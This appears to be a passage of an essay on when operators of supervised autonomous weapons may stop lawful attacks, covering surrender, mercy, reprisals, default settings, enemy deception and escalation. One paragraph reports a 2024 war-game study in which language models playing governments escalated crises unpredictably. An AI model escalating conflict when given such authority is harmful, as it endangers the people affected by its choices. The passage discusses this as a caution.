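Some critics object to an autonomous weapon killing a soldier even if a person would have fired too. They argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a life and so treats its victim as an object. Shany and Shereshevsky quote two well-known versions of the objection. Peter Asaro argues that justice depends on human reason and that people cannot delegate it to an automated process. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations expert on unlawful killings, warned that if machines use all the force the law allows, they will kill people a human would have spared. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a meeting of independent experts, concludes that humans must keep control over the use of force for ethical as well as legal reasons.

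This objection may also count against artillery, since gun crews kill people they never see and nobody considers each victim before the shell lands. Shany and Shereshevsky themselves say it is unclear what separates a soldier's decision to attack a lawful target from the decision of those who programmed and deployed a machine to attack the same target. A defender of the objection could reply that the gun crew at least chose to fire at that place and time. But the difference is in how specific the decision was, and a commander who activates a munition over one trench for ten minutes has also made a quite specific decision.

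People who accept the objection also disagree about whether a veto answers it. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?* that, as a general rule, a person should choose each target. They would accept a veto only as an internationally agreed exception, such as for weapons that defend a crewed ship or an occupied base. Miller (2025), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)*, would prohibit unsupervised weapons but thinks some supervised ones may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions. A veto can plausibly answer the objection only if the operator really looks at the person on the screen.

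The objection that machines should not select people to attack gives an operator no reason to stop one such attack rather than another. It applies equally to every soldier in the trench, including those who are shooting. An operator who holds this view should tell the commander before activation and ask for other duties. The man's half-raised hand, by contrast, is a reason to stop the attack on him in particular.

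### Recognising surrender

Sparrow (2015) explains in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* why a machine may struggle to interpret that hand. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit to the enemy's control, and intends to signal this so plainly that the enemy would be negligent to miss it. Recognising surrender therefore requires recognising intentions, which people did far better than machines when Sparrow was writing. The man at the trench may keep looking back because he wants to stop fighting but fears his own side might shoot him if he shows it plainly.

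The signals of surrender also depend on the kind of unit. Tank crews typically turn the turret to face backwards, open the hatches and stand on or beside the tank. A submarine can surface and fly a white flag. Aircraft in combat have no widely agreed signal. Sparrow thinks surrender is hardest to recognise among infantry and irregular fighters in towns or jungle. Troops who just stop shooting have not surrendered, since they may lawfully keep quiet in the hope that the enemy will ignore them.

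A surrender can also be a trick. Sparrow warns that if a weapon always accepted a signal of surrender, enemies would give it whenever they were in danger and resume fighting once the weapon had left. A deceived patrol can lose people because it has to come into the open to take the prisoner, whereas calling off a munition does not by itself expose anyone. The operator can therefore accept a much less certain signal than a patrol could, provided that no friendly troops are within range of the man's rifle.

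A munition can't take prisoners. Sparrow thinks that soldiers who surrender to a machine are free to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time if no crewed unit is near enough to take them into custody. Stopping the attack therefore achieves more if the operator can send a patrol to collect the targeted soldier. Without a patrol, the operator may only have postponed the fight, though the soldier may also use the time to desert.

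Sparrow sets out three standards for how well a machine might have to recognise surrender: as well as soldiers actually do, as well as soldiers who make every reasonable effort, or almost perfectly. If the aim is only to reduce deaths, matching real soldiers is enough. But he argues that anyone who thinks each surrendering person has a right to protection should demand at least the second standard. That standard is also better for a supervised weapon, because looking for ten seconds at someone who may be surrendering is a reasonable effort and has almost no drawback.

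Sparrow discusses a torpedo that takes up to 40 minutes to reach a ship. If the ship surrenders after the launch and nobody can recall the torpedo, he considers the result a tragedy but not a crime. An operator with a working abort control does not have that excuse. Sparrow is more troubled by weapons that search for a long time and find targets nobody has assessed. A commander may calculate that such a weapon is unlikely to hit anyone who has surrendered, but that calculation may not fulfill the force's obligation to the particular person it attacks.

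### Machines without fear or anger

In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), the American roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could behave better than soldiers. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, he says, so it can wait when a target is uncertain. Its designers can leave out fear and anger. It can also combine information from more sensors than a person can, and it need not distort new information to fit earlier assumptions, as the crew of the Vincennes seems to have done.

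Arkin supports this with a 2006 survey of American soldiers and Marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property unnecessarily. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that troops should treat civilians with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all civilians should count as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

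These figures are evidence against trusting soldiers' feelings, but they do not show that a machine would do better. Arkin wrote that it was too early to know whether his project would succeed, and he listed distinguishing combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems. By contrast, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) describes modern autonomous weapons as a step towards less brutal warfare despite their real limitations.

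Arkin also cites interviews with 400 American soldiers from the Second World War, according to which only 15% had fired at the enemy in an engagement, although 80% had had the chance. Historians have since challenged that figure. Arkin treats it as evidence of how hard it is to turn people into fighters. If it is right, Shany and Shereshevsky could use it to show how much killing human reluctance prevents.

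The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that anyone who counts human compassion in favour of human control must also count the times when soldiers deliberately kill civilians. This is a strong objection to replacing a careful machine with a rifleman, but a much weaker one to giving an operator the power only to stop attacks. Such an operator can spare someone out of mercy but, even when angry, can do no more than let the machine attack a target it has already selected. The remaining danger is that stopping an attack may endanger the people the weapon was protecting.

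Distance may make mercy less common. Arkin writes that soldiers who kill from far away can avoid thinking of their victims as people, and cites drone operators in Nevada who bomb targets in Afghanistan. An operator watching a screen may feel less sympathy for the man at the trench than Orwell felt for the soldier he saw holding up his trousers.

### When mercy is partial or costly

Orwell's sympathy depended on a detail that an infrared camera might not have shown. An operator may likewise pity a young soldier who looks like his brother and feel nothing for an older man who makes the same gesture. The survey Arkin cites linked losing a team member to more ethical violations, so an operator who has recently lost a friend may be less likely to spare the man at the trench.

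An operator who spares one soldier but not another still saves a life, and a soldier who may lawfully be killed has no right to be spared because someone else was. But if operators regularly spare members of one ethnic group and not another, the force is discriminating. An operator can reduce this risk by relying on what the soldier does, such as leaving his rifle on its strap, and by asking whether the same behaviour from any other soldier would be enough to stop the attack.

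Mercy can also cost lives. If the operator stops the munition and the man then fires on a patrol, the patrol pays for the operator's decision. The threshold rule for uncertain identifications can include both concerns. Here p is the chance that he is surrendering, H the harm of killing him if he is, and M the cost of sparing him if he is not. The rule gives no weight to the life of a soldier who is still fighting. If the operator gives it a weight of h, stopping is better when

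p > (M − h) / (M − h + H)

If H is nine times M, setting h to half of M lowers the threshold from 10% to about 5%. If h is larger than M, the operator should spare the man, as Orwell did, even if the man is certainly still fighting. But if the man is about to fire a machine gun at eight people, M is so much larger than h that mercy hardly changes the answer. Nobody can measure h, but under the formula mercy matters most when sparing the soldier endangers few people.

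### How much risk soldiers must accept

Moral philosophers disagree about how much danger a force should accept for its own soldiers to spare civilians. In 2005 the Israeli philosopher Asa Kasher and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, whose life the state also has a duty to protect. Kasher and Yadlin hold terrorists mainly responsible for the danger when they operate among civilians in territory the state doesn't control. In their view, the state must still try to limit harm to those civilians, but it need not put its soldiers' lives at greater risk to do so.

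Avishai Margalit, another Israeli philosopher, and Walzer replied in 2009 that soldiers must take some additional risk because their fire endangers the civilians. They asked readers to imagine that Hezbollah had captured an Israeli kibbutz and was hiding among the people there, who might be Israelis, foreign volunteers or villagers from Lebanon. Margalit and Walzer argued that the Israeli army should take the same care in each case, so an army should treat the other side's civilians as it would its own.

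Kasher and Yadlin are right that a state has special duties to the people it orders into danger. But those duties do not explain why a civilian's protection should depend on who controls the territory, since the civilian has usually had no say in that. Margalit and Walzer's rule is easier to apply, because an operator can ask whether they would stop the attack if the farmer beside the target were from their own town. But the rule does not settle how much risk to accept. Walzer had earlier set the limit roughly at the point where more risk would doom the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

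The dispute is about civilians, and a force owes less to the man at the trench while he is still fighting. Suppose a farmer is working 30 metres from him, and the expected harm is not legally excessive. If soldiers could spare the farmer only by going in closer, Kasher and Yadlin might say that they don't have to, while Margalit and Walzer would probably expect them to accept some danger.

That disagreement largely disappears if only the munition is at risk, because Kasher and Yadlin's argument is about soldiers' lives. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, say that a robot can never plead self-defence and should value civilian lives above its own existence. The operator should therefore be willing to lose the munition to protect the farmer, for instance by letting it circle within range of enemy guns for another look.

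But a machine may be protecting people, as the gun at a base does, and even a cheap munition may be the only support a patrol has. Schmitt and Thurnher note that states have a substantial interest in weapons that reduce the danger to their own forces. The operator therefore has to ask who will be in danger if the machine is lost or holds fire. If nobody will be, the machine's price is a poor reason to kill a farmer.

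### What the operator may decide alone

An operator should be free to stop an attack for moral reasons that concern the particular person on the screen, as long as stopping puts nobody else in serious danger. The commander should weigh, or the rules of engagement should cover, reasons that apply to a whole class of targets or that require some people to accept danger for others.

| Reason for stopping a lawful attack | Who should decide |
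|---|---|
| The target may be surrendering or helpless, but the signs are unclear | The operator, unless the delay would expose others to serious danger |
| The target is a harmless-looking soldier, as in Orwell's story | The operator, if orders leave room for it and nobody depends on the attack |
| Civilians are nearby, and another chance to attack is likely | The operator, who should suspend the attack and report why |
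| Sparing the target would put friendly troops or other civilians in serious danger | The commander, in advance where possible |
| The force should spare a whole class, such as retreating troops or mourners | The rules of engagement |
| A machine should never select people, or the war is unjust | The operator may refuse the duty beforehand, but only the commander or government can change the policy |

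An incident from 2006 illustrates the case of the mourners. The US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral, according to an Associated Press report cited by Arkin and colleagues. Arkin and colleagues think the law protected the cemetery as cultural property. Even if it did not, the decision would have belonged in the rules of engagement, because many crews may come across a funeral and should all respond the same way.

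This division of authority limits how far operators can act on their conscience. An operator who thinks retreating soldiers deserve mercy may have to let a lawful attack on them continue if the commander has considered the question and decided otherwise. A patrol has to know whether the weapon will protect it, and it cannot plan around the private views of each operator. The operator can still object and ask to be replaced.

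The man at the trench falls under the first row. If the munition can circle, the operator should suspend the attack, see whether he drops the rifle, and call a patrol if one is near. If the munition can't circle, the operator should still stop it unless he threatens somebody, because the force probably loses only one munition and the chance to kill one soldier. If he raises the rifle towards a friendly patrol, the operator should let the attack continue. The commander should tell operators beforehand that they may stop an attack when signs of surrender are unclear, and explain when they may not.

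### Why moral reasons cannot force an unlawful attack

Suppose the munition has held fire because its software recognises a wounded man who can no longer fight. The operator is convinced that the man murdered villagers that morning and wants to force the attack. Overriding the weapon to stop an attack would be lawful, because the law does not require the attack, but forcing this one would mean attacking someone the law protects. The man's crimes are a reason to capture and try him, but he keeps his protection however guilty he is.

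The operator may instead urgently need to save lives, for example because the man seems to be reaching for a detonator. If he is, he is committing a hostile act and has lost his protection, so the attack may be lawful. The operator then needs good evidence of what the man is doing, not a moral exception to the law.

Arkin and colleagues designed their software so that stopping an attack is easier than forcing one. An operator can stop the weapon instantly from the console, "like a big red button", as Arkin told Communications of the ACM. The system shows which mission obligations the stop neglects, but it doesn't require an explanation first. To force an attack, the operator must read why the software classified the attack as unlawful and accept each violation separately. A second person, ideally the operator's immediate superior, must also authorise it. The system then notifies military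 lawyers, and the people who gave the order take full responsibility.

The notice about neglected obligations may discourage a justified stop if it appears while the operator is deciding, so it would be better to show it afterwards. Those obligations come from the mission's rules of engagement, since the law never obliges anyone to kill the man at the trench. Arkin and colleagues tested only whether a prototype correctly displayed a mission's obligations and prohibitions before launch, with an experimenter playing an inexperienced user. They did not test whether the display or the notice improves decisions.

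Arkin and colleagues include a control for forcing an attack that the system has withheld. They base it on Walzer's view that leaders facing imminent catastrophe might have to break the laws of war, and would bear the guilt for doing so. That exception is controversial even for a head of government, and it does not fit an operator who has ten seconds and sees one field through one camera. Requiring two signatures makes a hasty decision less likely, but it does not make an unlawful attack lawful. Arkin and colleagues concede that it may be wise to leave out the forcing control so that the system can err only by holding fire. That is the better design for attacks on people the software has recognised as protected. If the software has misread the scene and one of them is a lawful target, the military can still send a weapon for which a human operator selects the target and answers for the choice.

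## When the enemy's weapons have no such limits

Suppose two forces are fighting over the same valley with loitering munitions. One force's munitions must break off or request instructions when a target leaves the authorised area, and their operator stops them when refugees appear. The enemy's munitions keep searching until they hit something or run out of fuel. The first force's operator may have to let a tank escape that the enemy's munitions would have destroyed, and may wonder why the limits should still apply.

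Some limits protect civilians, who have no say in how the enemy fights, and those stay in force whatever the enemy does. Others exist only because a government or commander chose them, and a force may relax these limits.

### What the law still requires

Article 51 of Additional Protocol I bans attacks on civilians and the use of civilians as shields. Under Article 51(8), one side's violations do not release the other side from its duties to civilians, including the precautions in Article 57. An operator must therefore stop an attack on a truck full of children even if an enemy munition destroyed a bus the day before.

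Customary law applies the same rule to states that are not party to the Protocol. Under Rule 140, the duty to respect IHL "does not depend on reciprocity" (quoted in Ukrainian Red Cross, *The Principle of Non-Reciprocity in International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). The 1949 Geneva Conventions also bind their parties "in all circumstances".

Under Article 60 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a serious breach by one party can entitle others to suspend the treaty. If a country breaks a trade agreement, for example, its partners may be able to stop granting it low tariffs. The article's fifth paragraph makes an exception for provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people, such as the ban on attacking civilians. Suspending that ban would take protection away from civilians who had no part in the breach, rather than penalize the government that committed it.

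Reciprocity still has a small role. According to the ICRC's casebook, it can affect whether a treaty applies between two states, but not whether a state must respect a treaty that does apply. If the enemy never joined Additional Protocol I, the Protocol might not govern the war, but both sides must still follow customary law.

The table sorts some of the limits on a weapon by where they come from.

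| Limit | Source | Can the force relax it because of the enemy? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the target turns out to be civilian | Law | No |
| Spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering | Law | No |
| Break off or ask outside the intended time and area | American policy | The government can, if the attacks remain lawful |
| Strike once, then wait for a check | The commander's order | The commander can, if the attacks remain lawful |
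| Spare a soldier who looks harmless | Conscience | Yes |

The condition in the third and fourth rows matters because a commander may have relied on the one-strike limit to make an attack near a village lawful. In that case, removing the limit would make the attack unlawful, even though the law contains no one-strike limit.

The operator should not relax any limit set by someone else. An operator who thinks the area is too small to catch the enemy's tanks can ask the commander to enlarge it, and the commander must then check the extra ground for civilians.

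### Reprisals

A government may want to respond to an enemy's violations with a reprisal, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the enemy obey the law again. Moir's *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law* lists the conditions customary law sets. The enemy must have broken the law first, and the aim must be to secure compliance, not revenge. The state must try other remedies first, give reasonable notice, announce the act as a reprisal and keep it proportionate to the original violation. The government must authorise the reprisal and end it once the enemy complies.

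An operator who lets a munition hit refugees because the enemy did so last week meets almost none of these conditions. The operator may not even know whether the enemy broke the law, since the enemy's attack may have been an honest mistake or a lawful strike that caused proportionate civilian harm. Using weapons that nobody supervises is also not a violation in itself, because no treaty bans them as a class.

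Treaties have also ruled out most of the possible targets of reprisals. States banned reprisals against prisoners of war in 1929. In 1949 they added the wounded and sick, medical staff and civilians in occupied territory, and in 1954 cultural property. Additional Protocol I extended the ban to civilians in the enemy's own territory in 1977. Moir concludes that parties to the Protocol can lawfully direct reprisals only at military objectives, for example by using a lawful weapon against them in a normally unlawful way.

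A few states dissent. Britain joined the Protocol but reserved the right to take otherwise prohibited measures if an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians, though only after a formal warning and a decision at the highest level of government. The United States, which has not joined, argued in 1987 that renouncing the option of such measures removes a deterrent that protects civilians on all sides. France, Germany, Italy and Egypt made vaguer declarations about responding by means that international law permits, without specifying whether those include reprisals against civilians.

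For these states, it matters whether the ban is also part of customary law. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that it is, but Britain's military manual describes the tribunal's reasoning as unconvincing, and the ICRC considers the evidence inconclusive. Moir thinks a customary ban probably exists or is developing. At the conference that drafted the Protocol, 77 of 94 states voted for Article 51 and only France voted against it. Since then, 174 states have joined the Protocol. But Moir thinks the customary ban probably does not bind Britain or the United States, because they have objected to it so consistently.

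The American argument has some merit when the enemy government cares about its own civilians, but it is weaker in practice because, as Moir notes, reprisals tend to hit people who were not responsible for the original violation and to start a cycle of further breaches. Moir also finds that retaliatory attacks appear to be common in the war between Russia and Ukraine, although neither government has unambiguously called any of them a reprisal. Even under the British reservation, the government decides whether to carry out a reprisal, not the operator.

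### What the enemy's conduct can change

The enemy's conduct can change what an operator is able to do, how urgent an attack is and what it would achieve. All three affect whether the law requires the operator to stop.

The law requires precautions that are feasible, meaning practicable in the circumstances, which depend partly on the enemy. A munition that could circle for ten minutes over an undefended road may survive for only two where the enemy has anti-aircraft guns, so the operator may lawfully check a truck fewer times. The force can cite this shortage of time because the enemy caused it, but couldn't if it had created the shortage itself.

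Because of the enemy's guns, the operator may check the truck for two minutes instead of ten, but a shorter check leaves more doubt about whether it carries soldiers or refugees. If the operator still cannot tell, a civilian truck must be presumed to be in civilian use, and the threat from the guns does not make it a military objective.

Urgency depends on what the target is about to do. Waiting a minute could lead to many deaths if a rocket launcher is raising its tubes towards a town, but would probably do little harm if it is driving back to its depot. In the threshold rule for uncertain identifications, the harm from stopping a valid attack (M) is therefore much higher for the launcher that is about to fire, and the operator can accept more doubt before stopping.

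The same facts affect proportionality. Destroying a launcher that has been firing on a town every night brings a larger military advantage than destroying one that has run out of rockets, so it can justify more expected harm to civilians. But the advantage has to be concrete and direct, so the enemy's general cruelty and the satisfaction of punishing the crew don't count towards it.

An enemy can also change an object's legal status. If soldiers put a radar on a school roof, the school may become a military objective. The soldiers may have broken the law, because Article 58 requires them, as far as feasible, to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. The pupils are still civilians, and the operator must stop the attack if the harm to them would be excessive.

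### Defence and attack

The case for reacting as fast as the enemy is strongest in defence against incoming weapons. The defenders cannot delay a missile, and at sea there may be no civilians for many kilometres. If the time test shows that nobody can intervene, the crew may have to rely on decisions the captain made beforehand.

An attacking force usually chooses when to strike. Even if the enemy's munitions strike without any check, a truck on the road is no harder to examine, and the operator's own munition can still circle. A commander's argument that "the enemy doesn't wait" is a reason to shoot down the enemy's munitions quickly, but not to hit its trucks quickly.

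Some cases fall between offence and defence. Attacking a launcher that is about to fire protects people in much the same way as an air-defence gun does. Defensive fire can also endanger civilians, since a base may share its airspace with a civilian airport, and a gun that defends a city drops fragments on the people below. The legal rules on attacks cover defence too, so a gun crew also has to take precautions. For operations at sea and in the air, Article 57 requires "all reasonable precautions", which is probably a little less demanding than everything feasible.

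The operator should ask what will happen in the next minute if the weapon holds fire, and who else might be in the target area. Whether the mission is offensive or defensive is only a rough guide to the answers.

### Twelve drones in 40 seconds

Suppose 12 objects that look like attack drones will all reach a base within 40 seconds. The operator needs five seconds to check each one, so there is time to check only eight. The commander has to decide in advance whether the guns will fire on the other four unless the operator objects, or hold fire until the operator approves.

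If all 12 are enemy drones, firing is clearly better, because holding lets four of them through. Firing may no longer be better if one of the 12 is a friendly helicopter. The table assumes that the operator checks the objects in random order and always identifies them correctly, and that the guns always hit.

| | Fire by default | Hold by default |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 are drones | All 12 destroyed | 8 destroyed, 4 get through |
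| 11 drones and one helicopter | All 11 drones destroyed, and a one-in-three chance of shooting down the helicopter | Helicopter safe, and on average 3.7 drones get through |

The helicopter has a one in three chance of being among the unchecked objects, because four of the 12 are unchecked. If H is the harm of shooting down the helicopter and M is the harm one drone does if it gets through, firing by default causes an average harm of H/3, and holding causes about 3.7M. These are equal when H is 11M, so the commander should hold by default only if losing the helicopter would be more than 11 times as bad as letting one drone through.

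If five people are in the helicopter and each drone would kill one person on average, fewer people die if the guns fire. If the drones are heading for an empty warehouse and would kill one person for every ten that arrive, H is 50 times M and the guns should not fire. They should also not fire if the other aircraft is a small airliner with 100 passengers and each drone would kill one person.

A commander may not know whether another aircraft is present. If one strays into only one raid in ten, firing by default is better unless H is more than 119 times M. By this count, the guns should fire even with the airliner's 100 passengers at risk, but the margin is narrow. A commander who has badly underestimated how often airliners pass will get the wrong answer, and so has good reason to ask the air traffic controllers instead of guessing.

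Whatever the calculation shows, the law still requires a commander who knows that a medical helicopter is due to do what is practicable to keep it out of danger, such as delaying its flight, rerouting it or marking its track so the guns cannot engage it. The commander must do this before weighing the risk to its patients against the risk to the base and leaving the guns to fire at whatever the operator has no time to check.

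Both defaults are worse than having time for all 12 checks. One operator could finish the checks if the radar detected the objects 20 seconds earlier. Two operators could finish without the extra time if they divided the sky. If neither is possible, the operator should start with the objects that look least like drones, because a random order wastes time on obvious drones. The commander can also set a different default for each sector, so that the guns fire over the empty desert and hold fire over the helicopter route.

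An enemy can respond by sending more drones, some of which can be cheap decoys without warheads. If 24 arrive in the same 40 seconds, the operator still checks only eight, and the number left unchecked rises from four to 16. The enemy thus has some control over what share of the drones the operator checks, so a base that expects large raids should set its defaults for the largest plausible raid.

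### How an enemy can exploit an override

An enemy who learns what makes an operator stop an attack can try to create those conditions. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and other deceptive countermeasures among the dangers of using autonomous weapons in war. It concludes that they make the weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. Tests in which nobody tries to deceive the sensors or the crew will therefore tend to overstate the weapon's reliability in combat.

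Decoys, camouflage and radio jamming are ordinary, lawful military measures. Painting a red cross on a rocket launcher is unlawful, and so is pretending to surrender in order to kill. But an operator who discovers such a trick may not then treat every red cross or raised hand as false, because real ambulances and people who are really surrendering will still appear.

Imitation weakens a sign as evidence. Suppose people in civilian clothes are visible on half of all civilian lorries but on only 2% of launchers. Seeing them is then 25 times more likely with a civilian lorry than with a launcher, which makes it good evidence that the vehicle is civilian. If the enemy orders its crews to dress like farmers, and half of the launchers now show people in civilian clothes, the sign is no longer evidence either way. The operator then has to rely on how common launchers are on that road and on signs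 that are harder to fake, such as raised launch tubes.

An enemy can exploit the rule for lost contact by jamming, which either makes the munitions hold fire or leaves nobody able to stop them. The commander has to choose between these outcomes before launch. A force can also look for the jammer, which has to transmit to work and is a military objective.

An enemy may park a launcher beside a school because it expects the operator's duty to civilians to stop the attack. Article 51 of Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians as shields, but the enemy's violation does not reduce the children's protection. The enemy can therefore benefit from breaking the law, which a commander may find hard to accept. But the operator may still be allowed to attack a very valuable target if the expected harm to civilians is not excessive, and may get another chance to attack if the enemy moves the launcher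 away from the school.

If every abort uses up a munition, false signals give the enemy an easy defence, but if the munition can circle and return, a false signal delays the attack by perhaps a minute. A force that can suspend and resume attacks therefore loses less to deception, and its operators will find it easier to give real civilians the benefit of the doubt.

Tighter limits on the area help because the crew knows a small stretch of ground better and can more easily notice something staged. Deciding earlier helps because the commander can study a suspicious site for a day instead of ten seconds. Varying procedures makes it harder for the enemy to learn which signs lead to a pause. A force can change the order of its checks or the sensor it uses for them, but it may not vary whether operators stop for civilians. It should also track how often operators stop attacks. If the rate rises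 from one in 20 to one in three, either more civilians are using the road or the enemy has learned which signs lead to a pause.

### Speed and escalation

The military argument against restraint is that a force that waits for human decisions will lose to one that doesn't. Schmitt and Thurnher made this argument in 2013, when they predicted that operational pressure would lead the United States to stop keeping a human in the loop. They described combat as a cycle in which each side tries to observe, orient itself, decide and act faster than the other. They wrote that a force without fully autonomous weapons would always be too slow, "thereby ceding initiative on the battlefield".

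Schmitt and Thurnher gave two further reasons: an enemy can jam or hack the link between an unmanned weapon and its operator, and remote control takes many people, at least 55 for one Predator drone by some estimates. They quoted Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and well-known critic of autonomous weapons, who also thought that keeping a human in control of targeting might become a military disadvantage. Both sides of the debate can therefore agree that speed has military value but disagree about what to do.

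The three reasons support different conclusions. A shortage of people is a reason to automate more of the flying and navigation, while humans still select the targets. Jamming is a reason to use a link that is harder to jam, or to set narrow limits before launch. Only speed is a reason to remove the human decision, and it applies where the decision has to be made within seconds, which happens mostly in defence. Taking 15 seconds to look inside a truck rarely changes the outcome of a battle.

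A force that supervises its weapons can still act fast. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves say that the only substantive difference between supervised and fully autonomous weapons is a human who watches and can override. A ship's captain can therefore supervise the guns closely on a quiet day and rely on preset limits during a missile attack. The force is at a real disadvantage only if its weapons lack a faster setting or it never trained to use one.

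Opponents argue that matching an unrestrained enemy makes both sides less safe. In 2017, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer argued that autonomous weapons would spread easily, drive an arms race and make crises less stable. They imagined two swarms in close contact, each programmed to react within seconds. If one system mistook a glint of sunlight for a rocket's flame, the swarms could start exchanging fire before any person understood what had happened.

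Paul Scharre, a former American soldier who led the group that drafted the first version of Directive 3000.09, calls this danger a "flash war". He compares it with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down about 9% within minutes. Prices began to recover after the exchange automatically paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, but no equivalent body can impose a pause on two armed forces.

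The comparison is imperfect because trading programs interact every day and leave records that engineers can study. Weapons from hostile countries usually interact for the first time in a crisis, which makes the danger harder to estimate and possibly worse. The ICRC also warns of unforeseen interactions with enemy weapons, and says that complex swarms may behave in ways nobody designed, so that a commander could predict their effects only as probabilities.

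An automatic exchange of fire requires both sides to respond automatically, so an operator on one side who can hold fire may be able to stop it, much as the five-second pause did. This is the best argument for keeping an override even when the enemy has none. But the side that pauses may be hit by the next salvo while it waits to see whether the first was an accident.

The strength of the argument depends on whether the countries are already at war. Once they are fighting on a large scale, one mistaken shot at an enemy drone is unlikely to make things much worse. Between two navies facing each other in peacetime, the same shot could start a war. During a standoff, a commander should therefore leave as little as possible to automatic return fire, and should tell operators that a possible accident is a reason to pause if the crew can survive the pause. The crew still has the right to defend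 the ship, but firing at an approaching missile differs from firing back at the ship that launched it.

If both sides accepted the same limits, neither would gain by dropping them. Austria called for legal clarity at the September 2026 meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, and warned that many different national approaches could undermine international law. Russia had told the meeting that autonomous weapons have big advantages and could reduce the harm of war. Even with an agreement, a government could hardly tell from outside whether an enemy's gun had a supervising operator or was running alone, since the two settings may look identical. Limits on visible things, such as where states deploy the weapons, would be easier to check.

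### Evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine provides the most evidence of how jamming affects remote control. Both sides jam drones heavily, and both have added software that keeps a drone on its target after the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that drones with this software hit their targets about 70 to 80% of the time, compared with 10 to 20% for manually piloted drones.

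That is a large gain, but it does not show that removing the human choice of target wins battles, because in most of these drones a pilot still picks the target and the software only completes the approach. The figures also count hits, not whether the drone hit the right thing, and comparing them would require knowing whether the pilots faced the same jamming and the same targets. They are good evidence that losing the link near the target is a serious handicap, but they do not measure the harm done when the operator loses the last chance to abort.

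Both armies also have a way to resist jamming while keeping the pilot in control. Some drones unwind a thin optical fibre behind them and send their video through it, so radio jamming has no effect. The fibre limits the drone's range, can snag or break, and suits a single drone better than a swarm. But it sometimes gives a force under heavy jamming an alternative to losing the drone or letting it choose its own targets.

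Russia's V2U munition can reportedly find and attack targets without an operator, which makes it closer to the enemy weapon this problem assumes. But the public description of it comes largely from Ukrainian intelligence, which is a party to the war, and nobody has published a reliable count of what V2Us have hit or how often they were wrong. The V2U is therefore evidence that such weapons have reached the battlefield, but not that they do better than supervised ones.

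Defences against drones can endanger civilian aircraft flying nearby. On 25 December 2024, Russian air defences damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet that was trying to land at Grozny, in southern Russia, during a Ukrainian drone attack. The jet crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. In October 2025 President Vladimir Putin acknowledged that Russian missiles launched at Ukrainian drones had exploded near the aircraft. No public evidence shows that a weapon selected the airliner by itself, so the case offers little evidence about autonomy. It does support the earlier point about defaults, because closing the airport before the air defences fired would have protected the passengers without relying on an operator to act in the last few seconds.

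Evidence from Ukraine cannot isolate the effect of the override itself. Measuring that would require comparing similar units in similar fighting, some with operators who could stop their weapons and some without, and counting the valid attacks lost and the wrong ones prevented. Neither army publishes how often its operators abort attacks. Many parts of the front also have few civilians, so a practice that does little harm there could do a great deal of harm in a town.

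### Evidence from war games

No two forces have yet fought a war in which most weapons on both sides chose their own targets, so researchers study the possibility through games in which people play governments and commanders. In 2020 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reported on a game about a future crisis in East Asia in which both sides had many autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to escalation the players did not intend. Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had to signal resolve, which suggests that an enemy may see a switch from supervised to unsupervised operation as a threat.

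The result supports Altmann and Sauer only weakly, because a single game can show that a chain of events is possible but not how likely it is. The designers decide how the simulated machines behave, so a game with more cautious machines might have ended calmly. The players also knew that nobody would die, which may have made them more willing to take risks than real commanders, or less afraid of losing.

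In 2024 a group of American researchers ran a different kind of game, with language models playing the governments. All five models escalated in some runs, in ways that were hard to predict. Those models are several generations old, and they were choosing national policies in text, a task that has little in common with comparing a radar signal with a target profile, as a weapon's software does. The study is a reason to be careful about giving a language model authority over a crisis, but a gun crew cannot use it to predict how its weapon will react to an enemy's.

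A force can get more useful evidence from exercises that represent its own side realistically. It can run the same drone raid with guns that fire by default and again with guns that hold fire by default, and include a friendly helicopter in some raids without telling the crew. After enough runs, the commander will know roughly how many drones would get through and how many helicopters would be shot down under each default. The trainers who play the enemy should be free to jam, send decoys and imitate civilians, because a crew that has only faced a cooperative enemy will not learn where its override can fail.

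## Recording the decision and answering for it

Suppose the operator doesn't abort the strike, and the munition over the road hits a truck and kills a family. Or suppose the operator aborts it because two figures look like children, and an hour later soldiers from that truck kill three members of a friendly patrol. Either way, somebody will ask whether the operator decided properly. The answer may lead to a trial, a dismissal or a payment to the families, and it should affect how the force uses the weapon next time.

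| Outcome | Who may have to answer for it | Under what law |
|---|---|---|
| The operator rightly stops an attack | Nobody for the stop, but the commander may have to explain why the weapon selected that target | IHL, if the activation was unlawful |
| The operator wrongly stops an attack | The operator, or the commander who set the abort criteria | National military law |
| The operator rightly lets an attack continue | Nobody | None |
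| The operator wrongly lets an attack continue | The operator, the commander and the state | Criminal law, military discipline and the law of state responsibility |

A right outcome can still hide a bad decision, for example if the operator never looked at the screen.

### When failing to stop an attack is a crime

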